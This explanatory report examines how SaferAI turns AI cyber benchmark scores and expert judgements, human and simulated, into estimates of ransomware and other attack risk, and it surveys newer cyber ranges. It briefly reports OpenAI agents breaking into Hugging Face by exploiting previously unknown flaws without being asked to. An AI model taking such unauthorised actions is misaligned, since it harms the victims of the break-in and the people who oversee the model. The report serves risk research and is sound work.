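For Cybench, the modellers ranked tasks by the fastest human solve time. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study for the method, recommends such a measure because it lets researchers check whether difficulty rises smoothly. If it doesn't, a small gain in score might correspond to a large jump in what attackers could do. Solve time is still a noisy measure, since some tasks take hours because they are tedious, and the fastest team may have been unusually lucky or skilled.

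BountyBench has no such measure, and the modellers found that the size of the bounty was a poor guide to difficulty. They had a language model rank the tasks in four ways instead:

1. by giving each task a difficulty score;
2. by estimating how long a person would need;
3. by repeatedly picking the easiest task left on the list;
4. by repeatedly picking the hardest task left on the list.

They then merged the four rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each candidate's positions. With three invented tasks, where 1 is the easiest position, it works like this:

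| Task | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 | Ranking 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

Rankings 2 and 3 each disagree with the others about one pair of tasks, but the totals still put A first and C last. A Borda count reduces the effect of isolated errors like these, but it can't correct an error that all four rankings share. That is a real possibility when a language model produced all four. SaferAI also had a cybersecurity expert rank some of the tasks and compared the expert's order with the model's.

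### From a score to a single task

An AI system rarely solves every task up to some point on the list and none beyond it, so SaferAI needed a rule for turning uneven results into a single position.

The best BountyBench result it knew of in October 2025 came from OpenAI's o3 model running in Codex, the company's coding agent. The system had solved five Detect tasks, which SaferAI's list ranks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. The rule is to add up those ranks and then count up from the easiest task until the running total would exceed the sum:

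**3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113**

**1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105**

Adding task 15 would bring the second total to 120, which is too high, so SaferAI placed the system at task 14. It then used the experts' estimates for task 14 as the model's estimates for the best AI of the time.

The rule assumes that a system at task 14 can also solve tasks 1 to 13, but the system had solved only two of the 14 easiest tasks, plus three much harder ones. Other reasonable rules would have given very different answers. Counting the solved tasks would put the system at task 5, and taking the hardest one it solved would put it at task 41.

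Adding up ranks also treats some very different systems as equal. A system that solved only the hardest task, ranked 47, would be placed at task 9, because the first nine ranks add up to 45. So would a system that solved only the nine easiest tasks. A state trying to get into one well-defended network would much prefer the system that can find the hardest flaw, while a gang making 200 attempts a year on small firms might prefer the one that reliably finds easy flaws. For each attacker, the model would give the same estimate whichever system they used.

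SaferAI had less detail for Cybench. Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks it attempted, or about 20. SaferAI's list has 42 tasks, because the benchmark's files include two more than its paper. SaferAI assumed that Sonnet 4.5 would have failed the other five and placed it at task 20. Two other methods, which used Anthropic's separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, gave almost the same setting.

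That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts did not give estimates for every task. The human experts considered five Cybench tasks, ranked 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38. Any system placed between 11 and 23 gets the estimates for task 11, so different methods can easily give matching results. Under the same rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was credited with about half of what it had solved. The simulated experts, which are language models answering as specialists, considered ten tasks per benchmark, including Cybench task 19 and BountyBench task 14.

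On BountyBench, the error for the human experts may go the other way. SaferAI matched the model to the hardest task the experts had considered that ranked below 14. Its explanation lists that task at rank 13, but its table of selected tasks lists it at 16. If the table is right, SaferAI should have followed its rule to the next task down, which ranks third from the bottom.

Even with better difficulty rankings, the hardest task solved would be a poor summary of a system whose performance is uneven. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its evaluation of OpenAI's system, the security company Irregular sorted real software and hardware targets by predicted difficulty. An older system, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, although neither solved any challenges in the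 top group, Elite.

With SaferAI's software, a modeller could spread the probability over several tasks, say 40% on task 5, 40% on task 14 and 20% on task 41, instead of assigning the system to one task with certainty. This would be a partial fix, because the range of estimated losses would then include some of the uncertainty about where the system belongs.

### Matching benchmarks to risk factors

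Each risk factor in a model depends on one benchmark. For scenario 5, SaferAI matched them as follows.

| Risk factor | Benchmark | SaferAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | BountyBench | Tasks include exploiting services that face the internet |
| Execution | BountyBench | Tasks run in a realistic environment |
| Privilege escalation | BountyBench | Some tasks target it directly |
| Number of attackers | BountyBench | Should rise with ability at the early steps |
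| Attempts per attacker | BountyBench | Should rise with ability at the early steps |
| Lateral movement | Cybench | A few tasks involve several servers |
| Impact | Cybench | Cryptography tasks relate to encrypting files |
| Ransom negotiation | Cybench | Good encryption may strengthen the demand |
| Ransom size | Cybench | Good encryption may strengthen the demand |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | Good encryption makes data harder to recover |

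The modellers acknowledge that several of these are poor fits. Neither benchmark suits lateral movement or ransom negotiation, and they suspect that the size of a ransom has little to do with performance on either benchmark. The argument from cryptography is particularly weak here because the affiliates in scenario 5 use the ransomware operator's software, which already encrypts files well enough to lock victims out. An AI that is better at cryptography puzzles would add little to that encryption, and it would not necessarily be good at negotiating with victims.

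The phishing scenarios have a similar gap, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. SaferAI assumes that skill at hacking tasks gives some indication of skill at the rest of the attack, and lists this assumption as a limitation.

In scenario 5, the poor fits matter less than the BountyBench rows, because most of the possible uplift depends on BountyBench, the benchmark with the less reliable ranking. If AI made the three steps tied to BountyBench certain to succeed, there would be 4.8 times as many successful attacks, compared with 1.9 times as many if it did the same for lateral movement and impact, the two steps tied to Cybench. BountyBench scores also determine the modelled numbers of attackers and attempts, which have no natural upper limit.

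### Has AI reached the saturated level?

SaferAI published results for two levels of AI capability. The state-of-the-art level represents the best AI of October 2025, and the saturated level represents an AI that solves the hardest tasks the experts considered. The hardest task they considered was the top task on BountyBench but task 38 of 42 on Cybench, so "saturated" is a slight overstatement for Cybench.

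AI has passed the saturated level on Cybench, and the state-of-the-art setting was out of date within about six months. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks Anthropic gave it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them. Accounts differ on whether Opus 4.6 did this on the first attempt or within 30 attempts. AI World reports that Mythos Preview needed only one attempt and that Anthropic now considers the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression".

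BountyBench is harder to judge because the published results cover ten agents from 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page, which breaks results down by task, has data for only 28% of agent-task combinations. SaferAI complained in 2025 that the public leaderboard omitted newer systems. Current AI would almost certainly score far above 12.5%, since Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. That doesn't establish that it could solve the hardest BountyBench task. A new score could also overstate a recent system's ability, because many of the flaws and their fixes are public and the system's training data may include them.

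In scenario 5, therefore, the five factors tied to Cybench belong at the saturated level, and the five tied to BountyBench belong between the two settings or at the higher one. The state-of-the-art results are probably an underestimate for AI in December 2026.

The saturated results may be too low as well. The experts pictured a system that could only just solve the hardest task, and a far more capable system gets the same estimate. Saturation has already misled people comparing AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group, found that some observers had thought GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were about equally good at hacking, partly because both scored close to the maximum on the benchmarks they used. The released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw.

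### What a score leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that benchmark results should not be treated as evidence of risk at all. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it leads to an attack, and estimating the consequences. A benchmark identifies the hazard and provides part of what is needed to estimate how often attacks occur. It can't show whether criminals will adopt the technology, which depends on how much money it saves them, how easy it is to use, how many victims they can attack at once, and whether it helps them avoid detection.

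Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write fluent emails cheaply. Another count of phishing fell suddenly in March 2023, when a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that writing the emails had not been what limited the scammers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible reply, in which case a test of how convincingly AI writes would measure the wrong skill.

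The example is now old, and Anthropic's study of banned accounts showed that attackers have since found uses for AI at every stage of an attack, but the general argument still holds. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after comparing the main benchmarks, which differ in their tasks, the tools they give the AI and their criteria for success. It warns against treating their scores as points on a common scale or as estimates of how likely a real incident is.

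SaferAI's models partly address this objection, because the chance of success is only one of their four factors. But SaferAI ties the other three to the same two benchmarks. Knowing that a system can find a certain flaw in a code library does little to help an expert estimate how many more people will take up ransomware. The expert must rely almost entirely on general knowledge, and a better benchmark score would not make the estimate much more reliable.

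In an online discussion of the models, a critic argued that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were a poor guide to its likely effects. SaferAI's researchers largely agreed, replying that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of their current approach. Some of their experts had complained that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the step they were estimating, and the researchers had already concluded in their pilot study that building more capture-the-flag exercises "won't help". They are now adding cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI to attack, along with transcripts of what systems do during tests, records of incidents and other public evidence.

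Benchmarks can still serve as warnings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had given good reason to expect that AI could carry out the July break-in, which required exploiting at least three previously unknown flaws. The benchmarks and assessments gave much less reason to expect that the agents would choose to do it.

### Newer tests

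The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs some of the best-known cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI systems solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, without human help in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The table lists this result with others from 2026, including one from Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026).

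| Test | What the AI has to do | Results | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Complete a 7-step attack on industrial controls | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 runs | AISI |
| Zero Energy | Break into a better-defended network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none | AISI |
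| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many stages | GPT-6 Astra 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws | GPT-6 Astra 86 of 226, GPT-5.6 Sol 34 of 226 | Irregular |
| CyberBench | Find and patch security bugs | Best system 80%, GPT-5.6 Sol 76% | Vals AI |

Cyber ranges test whether a system can link one step to the next better than capture-the-flag exercises do. They would be a suitable indicator for lateral movement, for which SaferAI had no good one. They could also inform estimates of the number of attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, whereas SaferAI assumed that an average attempt in scenario 5 takes one person about five days of work.

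However, a modeller couldn't use the 12 out of 12 directly as a chance of success, because Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave the AI a head start and that no security team was watching. The lack of defenders might not matter much for the small firms in scenario 5, but would matter a great deal for an attack on a defence contractor. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, which matches SaferAI's assumption that attackers have full access to the system's abilities.

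Each range is also a single network, the same problem that led SaferAI to reject attack trees. AISI would have to vary the design many times before its results could represent small firms in general. A pass or fail for the whole range doesn't show which step AI made easier, so the modellers would also need to know how far each failed run got.

Irregular's shorter tests show why separate results for each step of an attack are useful. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Estimating every step from one overall score would have raised the estimate for evasion along with the others.

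Another candidate is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that METR's results imply this length has doubled about every 4.2 months for software work since late 2024, or grown roughly sevenfold a year, and that AISI considers its own cyber estimates consistent with that. Task length has no maximum, so the measure can't saturate as long as testers can find longer tasks. But as with Cybench's solve times, long tasks are sometimes tedious rather than difficult, and the measure doesn't separate one attack step from another.

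Tests of exploit development are more specific. ExploitBench, published in May 2026, gives an AI 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and awards credit for 16 signs of progress towards a working attack. This partial credit would help experts see where a system gets stuck. British and American government evaluators soon used the benchmark to assess a Chinese system in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By early September, about four months after ExploitBench was published, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, so the benchmark could no longer measure improvement in the best AI.

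None of these tests meets all five of SaferAI's criteria. The strongest systems have already saturated Zero Energy and ExploitBench. FrontierCyber is far from saturated, but its difficulty groups don't put the tasks in a usable order. Combining several indicators for each factor is probably sensible, but the number of estimates needed grows quickly. With five levels of ability on one benchmark, an expert gives five estimates per factor. Two benchmarks with five levels each make 25 combinations, and three make 125. For the ten factors in scenario 5, moving from one benchmark to two would raise the number of estimates per expert from 50 to 250, unless the modellers asked only about combinations that real systems are likely to show.

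## Asking experts, human and simulated, how much AI helps

SaferAI needed numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much more often a ransomware gang would succeed if it had an AI system that could solve a particular Cybench task. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do something with and without AI, could in principle provide some of these numbers. But they are expensive and cover only existing AI systems, and researchers can't recruit a leading state's hackers for a trial attack on a defence contractor. The modellers therefore relied on expert judgement, as nuclear regulators do when they lack data.

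In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in scenario 5, the ransomware attacks on small and medium firms. Simulated experts estimated it in all nine scenarios, so the AI-assisted figures for the other eight rest on simulated experts alone.

### Nine experts and 50 estimates each

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine agreed to participate. The nine are a convenience sample, meaning the researchers took whoever was available. People willing to spend weeks on a study of AI-enabled attacks may take the threat more seriously than those who decline.

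The survey followed the IDEA protocol, a form of Delphi study named after its four stages:

1. **Investigate:** each expert studies the background material and makes a first set of estimates alone.
2. **Discuss:** the experts compare their estimates and reasons.
3. **Estimate:** each expert makes a second and final set of estimates.
4. **Aggregate:** the researchers combine the final estimates mathematically.

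The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people examine their reasons. The experts do not have to agree at the end. SaferAI held the discussion online, and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) questioned the experts about their reasoning. The experts made both sets of estimates in their own time.

Each question named the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI could solve. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define this as solving the task more than nine times out of ten, solving easier tasks too, and usually failing at harder ones. They encouraged the experts to think about what else such a system could probably do, since few attackers need to solve that exact task. The experts also received the baseline estimates and background on past attacks.

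They gave four numbers in reply. For initial access, where the baseline is 60%, an expert might have answered:

- best guess: 75%
- lowest plausible value: 62%
- highest plausible value: 90%
- confidence that the true value lies between those two: 80%

Experts asked for a range at a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, often make it too narrow. The protocol instead lets them choose the range and then say how confident they are in it, which tends to reduce this overconfidence.

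Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five benchmark tasks for each of ten risk factors. This meant giving 200 numbers, explaining them, and reviewing them after the discussion. Murray and colleagues estimate that one scenario required up to a month of part-time work, which is the main reason they surveyed human experts about only one.

To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. In scenario 5, that excluded discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Each step has little room for improvement, but an attacker gets through all four only 59% of the time (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85). An AI that made all four certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success by about 70%, and the experts had no way to include that in their estimates.

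### The March 2025 pilot

SaferAI had tried the method on a much smaller scale in its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The pilot covered one step of one attack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company must develop malware and run it there. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated how that chance would change if the group had help from an AI that could solve a given Cybench task. They did this for five tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours.

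The researchers invited 20 people, and nine attended a two-hour online workshop. They included Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, who had argued that tests of AI's hacking ability miss much of what determines real-world risk. The experts worked in two groups because some people's views tend to get lost in larger groups. They spent 15 minutes on each task, with seven and a half minutes to read about it and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise.

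Two participants left after an hour, and the researchers excluded the answers of two others who misunderstood the question. This left seven experts for the two easiest tasks and five for the rest. The table shows the average final estimate in each group, calculated from the individual answers the researchers published.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
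|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* concludes that the AI of early 2025 raised criminals' chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that AI able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The latter range reflects a disagreement about the hardest task, where Group A thought such AI would nearly triple the criminals' chances and Group B thought it would multiply them by about 1.5.

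Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that a capture-the-flag task is a tidy, isolated problem, while developing real malware involves many connected problems at once. It also thought that few criminals would know how to get the most out of the AI.

The discussions may have caused part of the split. The groups' first answers on the easiest task were close together, apart from one expert in Group B who began at 75% and came down to 30% after talking to the others. By the second task, the gap was wide. On the fourth, the members of Group A began at 40%, 55% and 60% and ended at 55%, 60% and 60%. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a task resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. Such discussion can correct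 a misreading, but it can also make a few people's opinion look like independent agreement. With only three people in Group A and two in Group B, nobody can tell how much of the gap was there from the start.

Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate each time, because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty. Others asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how well they could use AI. The later study gave experts a more detailed scenario and far more time, and it put them in a single discussion. But it showed them all the tasks together, so they could still have felt pressure to raise each estimate.

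### How far the nine experts disagreed

In the full study, the experts' estimates of counts and damages varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If attackers already gain initial access 60% of the time, AI can multiply that chance by at most 1.67. The number of attackers has no such limit, so one expert can expect 12 groups and another 100.

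Disagreement about counts and damages also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen what criminals would do with AI that could solve the hardest tasks. Disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, though this may only be because estimates near 100% had little room to rise.

Estimates also rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest for factors tied to BountyBench than for those tied to Cybench. The experts may have found BountyBench more relevant, or the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. The data can't separate these explanations.

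Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's range on each estimate and the distance from the expert's best guess to the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened as their best guesses moved further from the average, and 0 would mean there was no such tendency. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

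At the low end, then, at least one expert was about as confident when their answers were far from the other eight experts' as when they were close. That could be overconfidence, or it could be reasonable if the expert knew something the others didn't. The researchers say their measure assumes everyone has equal access to information. Because it compares the experts with each other, all nine could be far from the truth and still score well.

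Two sets of answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated a risk factor at a third of its baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much worse off. Another gave the same estimate for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. When nine experts' answers are weighted equally, one mistaken answer makes up a ninth of the evidence on that factor.

### Skill or criminal connections

The experts' reasons are more informative than the spread of their numbers. When estimating the number of attackers, they disagreed about what keeps people out of ransomware now. Some thought the hardest part was being accepted as an affiliate. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI does nothing to help a stranger gain a gang's trust. Others expected newcomers to work without a gang by using old ransomware whose code is public, especially in countries where the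 law is weak. The reply was that victims pay only if they believe the threat, and they are more likely to believe a gang with a known name and a website where it publishes stolen data.

A third possibility was that existing ransomware groups would switch targets. The baseline counts only ten of about 200 groups of the right size. If AI made small firms more attractive targets, some of the other 190 might switch to them. This would have the same effect in the model as newcomers arriving, but it would be less serious for society, because a group that switches from large firms to small ones adds to the losses in scenario 5 and reduces them elsewhere.

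The experts broadly agreed that AI could save time on each attack, since finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them make up much of the work. They were less sure that groups would use the saved time to attack more often. More attacks bring more attention from the police, and a gang that earns enough may prefer to stay unnoticed. Benchmark scores provide almost no evidence about whether criminals would want to attack more often.

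### Weak groups and strong ones

For the execution step, some experts argued that AI would mainly help the weaker groups and so raise the average. Others pointed out that any group at OC3 must already be skilled. Just eight of the criminals who sell access to company networks account for 80% of the offers. The experts thought that ransomware affiliates were probably similar, in which case the weaker groups carry out few of the attacks.

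An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two strong groups make 1,600 of the 2,000 attempts a year and succeed 7% of the time, while eight weak groups make the other 400 and succeed 4% of the time. Together they succeed 128 times a year, as in the baseline. Now suppose AI doubles the weak groups' success rate and does nothing for the strong ones.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
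| Average chance of success per group | 4.6% | 7.8% | 1.7 |
| Successful attacks a year | 128 | 144 | 1.125 |

Two experts could agree completely about AI and still report very different uplifts. One who pictured the average group would report 1.7, and one who pictured the average attack would report 1.125. Only the second figure belongs in the model, because the model multiplies the chance of success by the total number of attempts.

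### What carries over from a coding task

The experts thought that an AI able to solve only the easier BountyBench tasks would barely raise the chance of initial access, but that one able to solve the harder tasks could bring it close to 100%, because those tasks involve the kind of flaw that lets an attacker in. They also noticed that the second-hardest of the five tasks was closer to a real attack on a website than the hardest one. An AI that could also solve the hardest task might therefore be more capable in general but not much more useful for gaining initial access.

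Later steps depend more on the victim. On privilege escalation, some experts argued that better AI would help against a firm's network with no known weakness only if it could find a new one. Others replied that most small firms set up their defences badly, so an AI that could navigate the network quickly would often succeed. Speed might also reduce the risk of getting caught, though less against automatic defences.

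Estimates for lateral movement varied widely, partly because an attacker can spread through a network either by exploiting flaws or by deceiving staff. A fairly weak AI could help with deception, but only a strong one could help exploit flaws, and each expert had to cover both with a single number. The harder Cybench tasks showed that an AI could keep trying after many failures, but in a real network, repeated failures can set off alarms.

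The chance that a victim pays the ransom was one of the probabilities the experts disagreed about most. Several found it hard to relate a Cybench task to a ransom negotiation at all. Older language models learned mostly from huge collections of text, and those that were good at coding were usually good at writing too. Developers now train models much more on problems with checkable answers, so a model can become far better at mathematics and code without becoming much more persuasive.

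The experts who expected some uplift thought that AI could pick out more damaging data to threaten the victim with, or help criminals who write poor English. The sceptics said that company policy usually decides whether a firm pays, and that police negotiators would be far better than an AI. They also noted that gangs already set the ransom at what they think a firm can afford, because a larger demand might put it out of business. Others imagined nastier attacks that could bring in much more, such as threats to harm a hospital's patients. Those attacks fall partly outside the scenario, which may explain some of the high estimates.

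### Why not ask for the total?

One objection to asking 50 questions is that the researchers could have just asked each expert how much AI would raise the annual losses. Murray and colleagues discuss a version of this objection in their methodology paper and accept much of it. Experts often know how something usually turns out without knowing every way it can happen, and a modeller who tries to list those ways will leave some out. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so their combined answers may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

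They reply that a single overall question makes experts do all the multiplication in their heads, while separate answers show which part of the attack matters most and where experts disagree. Suppose two experts both say that AI will double losses, so a single question would record them as agreeing. One thinks that twice as many groups will attack, and the other thinks that each attempt will be twice as likely to succeed. The first would want to keep newcomers away from the AI, while the second would want firms to strengthen their defences.

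Whether splitting the question also makes the answer more accurate depends on how the errors are related. Seven of the estimates in scenario 5 multiply together directly: the number of attackers, their attempts and five steps of the attack. Suppose an expert is typically wrong by 20% on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the expert is 20% too high on all seven, the product is too high by a factor of about 3.6.

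The pilot suggests that an expert's errors at different steps are related. Experts have a reason to give low estimates at every step if they think capture-the-flag tasks are a poor guide to real attacks, and high ones if they find those tasks impressive. Splitting the question into steps therefore probably does more to explain the disagreement than to make the total accurate. The researchers could test this with little extra work by also asking the same experts for the total and comparing it with the product of their answers.

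### Calibration and weighting

An expert is well calibrated if about 80% of the ranges they give with 80% confidence contain the true answer. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method of weighting experts, which uses this idea. Experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the researchers already know or soon will. The researchers then combine the experts' estimates for the questions they are studying, giving more weight to experts who were well calibrated and gave narrow ranges.

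SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises beforehand but weighted all nine equally. Equal weights are easy to defend when the researchers have no record of who is usually right, but they give an expert who adjusts for uncertainty the same influence as one who doesn't. In the pilot, the average for the hardest task was 58%, mostly because three of the five remaining experts were in Group A. Weights that favoured Group B would have brought the average closer to 38%.

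Some of the risk factors would make good test questions because they change from year to year and analysts publish figures for them. Experts could predict the next published figures for the share of ransomware victims who pay, the typical payment and the number of victims named on gangs' websites. The same exercise could compare asking a question directly with splitting it into parts. Half the experts would predict total ransom payments for the coming year. The other half would predict the number of attacks, the share of victims who pay and the average payment, and the researchers would multiply these three numbers to get a total.

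A good score on such questions would show that an expert understands the ransomware business, but it would still be limited evidence. The survey questions were about AI that did not exist and may never exist in quite that form, so nobody will ever be able to check most of the 50 answers directly.

### How the simulated experts work

The nine scenarios each had about ten risk factors and ten levels of AI performance on the relevant benchmark, so covering them all would have taken far more work than the human experts could give. SaferAI therefore had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five specialists, each described by background and outlook.

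| Role | Outlook in the description |
|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | Makes conservative estimates of what attackers can do |
| Malware reverse engineer | Stresses how hard malware is to build |
| AI and security researcher | Understands what language models can and can't do |
| Threat intelligence analyst | Knows how real attackers behave |
| Security compliance officer | Averse to risk, with a focus on how well security controls work |

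For each estimate, the model received one of these descriptions and the baseline figures. It broke the benchmark task into the actions needed to solve it, then assessed how hard they were and what else an AI with those abilities could do. It then made a first estimate, examined what its range would imply and gave final values. SaferAI used a single round because showing the simulated experts the combined estimates and asking again did not noticeably improve the answers.

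A second round usually helps human experts because they can learn from one another. The five simulated experts all drew on the same language model's knowledge, so they had little new information to share. Their answers are closer to varied answers from one well-read person than to a survey of five people.

One human expert then checked all the simulated uplift values for implausible ones. SaferAI has some evidence that such a reviewer can catch errors. In a separate test, described in the methodology paper, the researchers secretly changed three of 12 baseline probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But checking 12 figures is much easier than checking thousands, and the baseline concerns attacks that the reviewer has seen. A reviewer can reject an absurd estimate of what future AI would do but can't easily tell whether 12 attackers is more plausible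 than 20.

### The comparison with people

Scenario 5 is the only one that both human and simulated experts estimated. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of counts and damages were as much as 70% lower.

The two groups could agree closely on probabilities and still disagree about how much AI helps, because both started from the same baselines and could go no higher than 100%. Suppose the baseline for a step is 80%, the human experts say 90% and the simulated experts say 85%. The simulated estimate is less than 6% lower, but it implies only half as much improvement. Small differences also compound across steps. If the simulated experts were 6% lower on each of the five steps they estimated, their estimate of the overall chance of success would be 27% lower.

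The next table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for scenario 5.

| Risk factor | Baseline | State-of-the-art level | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
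| Impact | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

Three of the values drop slightly from the state-of-the-art level to the saturated level. Each value is the peak of a combined distribution, so small drops may mean little, but Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in other estimates, where the simulated experts sometimes expected less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task. That contradicts the question's premise that the AI can also solve all the easier tasks.

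The researchers suggest that the model may have based its estimates on how relevant a task was to the step instead of how hard it was. Its estimates may also have reflected difficulty better than SaferAI's own ranking did, which is plausible for BountyBench, where a language model produced the ranking. The human experts may look more consistent than they were, because they saw all the tasks together and could make each answer higher than the one before.

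The simulated experts raised many of the same arguments as the human experts, and also disagreed about whether skill or criminal organisation limits the number of attackers and whether groups would risk attacking more often. But they were more confident than the human experts that a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. They repeatedly described the 65% baseline for lateral movement as very high, even though an AI that raised it to 95% would increase the number of successful attacks by almost half. For the impact step, they expected little change from the 80% baseline, whereas some human experts put it at nearly 100% for the harder tasks.

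This caution fits SaferAI's earlier tests, in which the simulated experts' estimates and reasons resembled those of the more conservative human experts. Those experts tended to doubt that an AI that had solved all of Cybench would be much use in a real attack, since Cybench contains only capture-the-flag tasks. Some of the caution may also come from the role descriptions. The researchers told one simulated expert to be conservative about attackers and another to be averse to risk and focus on security controls. None of the five attacks networks for a living, although the methodology paper gives the example of a specialist whom companies hire to break into their systems. Rerunning the estimates with that role added would show how much the choice of roles matters.

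The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves. In a human group, that might be a sign of strong evidence, but here it may only mean that the five descriptions did not produce five distinct opinions. The human experts' uncertainty grew steadily with the ability of the AI, while the simulated experts' did not. The human pattern is more sensible, because AI far beyond anything yet seen should be harder to judge. The published ranges for the eight scenarios without human estimates are therefore probably too narrow.

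SaferAI ran several other checks. The simulated experts could tell harder Cybench tasks from easier ones from descriptions alone, and they changed their estimates in the right direction when the attackers or the defences became stronger. When the researchers described the same AI systems by their Cybench results and then by their BountyBench results, the two sets of uplift estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. These results show that the answers are orderly and repeatable, but the estimates could still be consistently too high or too low.

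Nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts are closer to the truth in scenario 5. The researchers think the simulated estimates may be systematically too low, which would mean the published increases in the other eight scenarios are also too low. They can't correct for this by applying the human-to-simulated ratio from scenario 5 everywhere, because the gap was largest for counts and damages, and these may behave very differently when the attacker is a state planning one power cut instead of a gang making 200 attempts a year. A small human survey covering even a few risk factors in one of the state scenarios would show whether the gap is similar there.

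### Can a good forecaster answer these questions?

SaferAI treats its questions as a kind of forecasting and cites 2024 research in which language models made reasonable but not fully accurate forecasts. It expects these forecasts to improve as the models do, and argues that the models only need to match human experts to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper.

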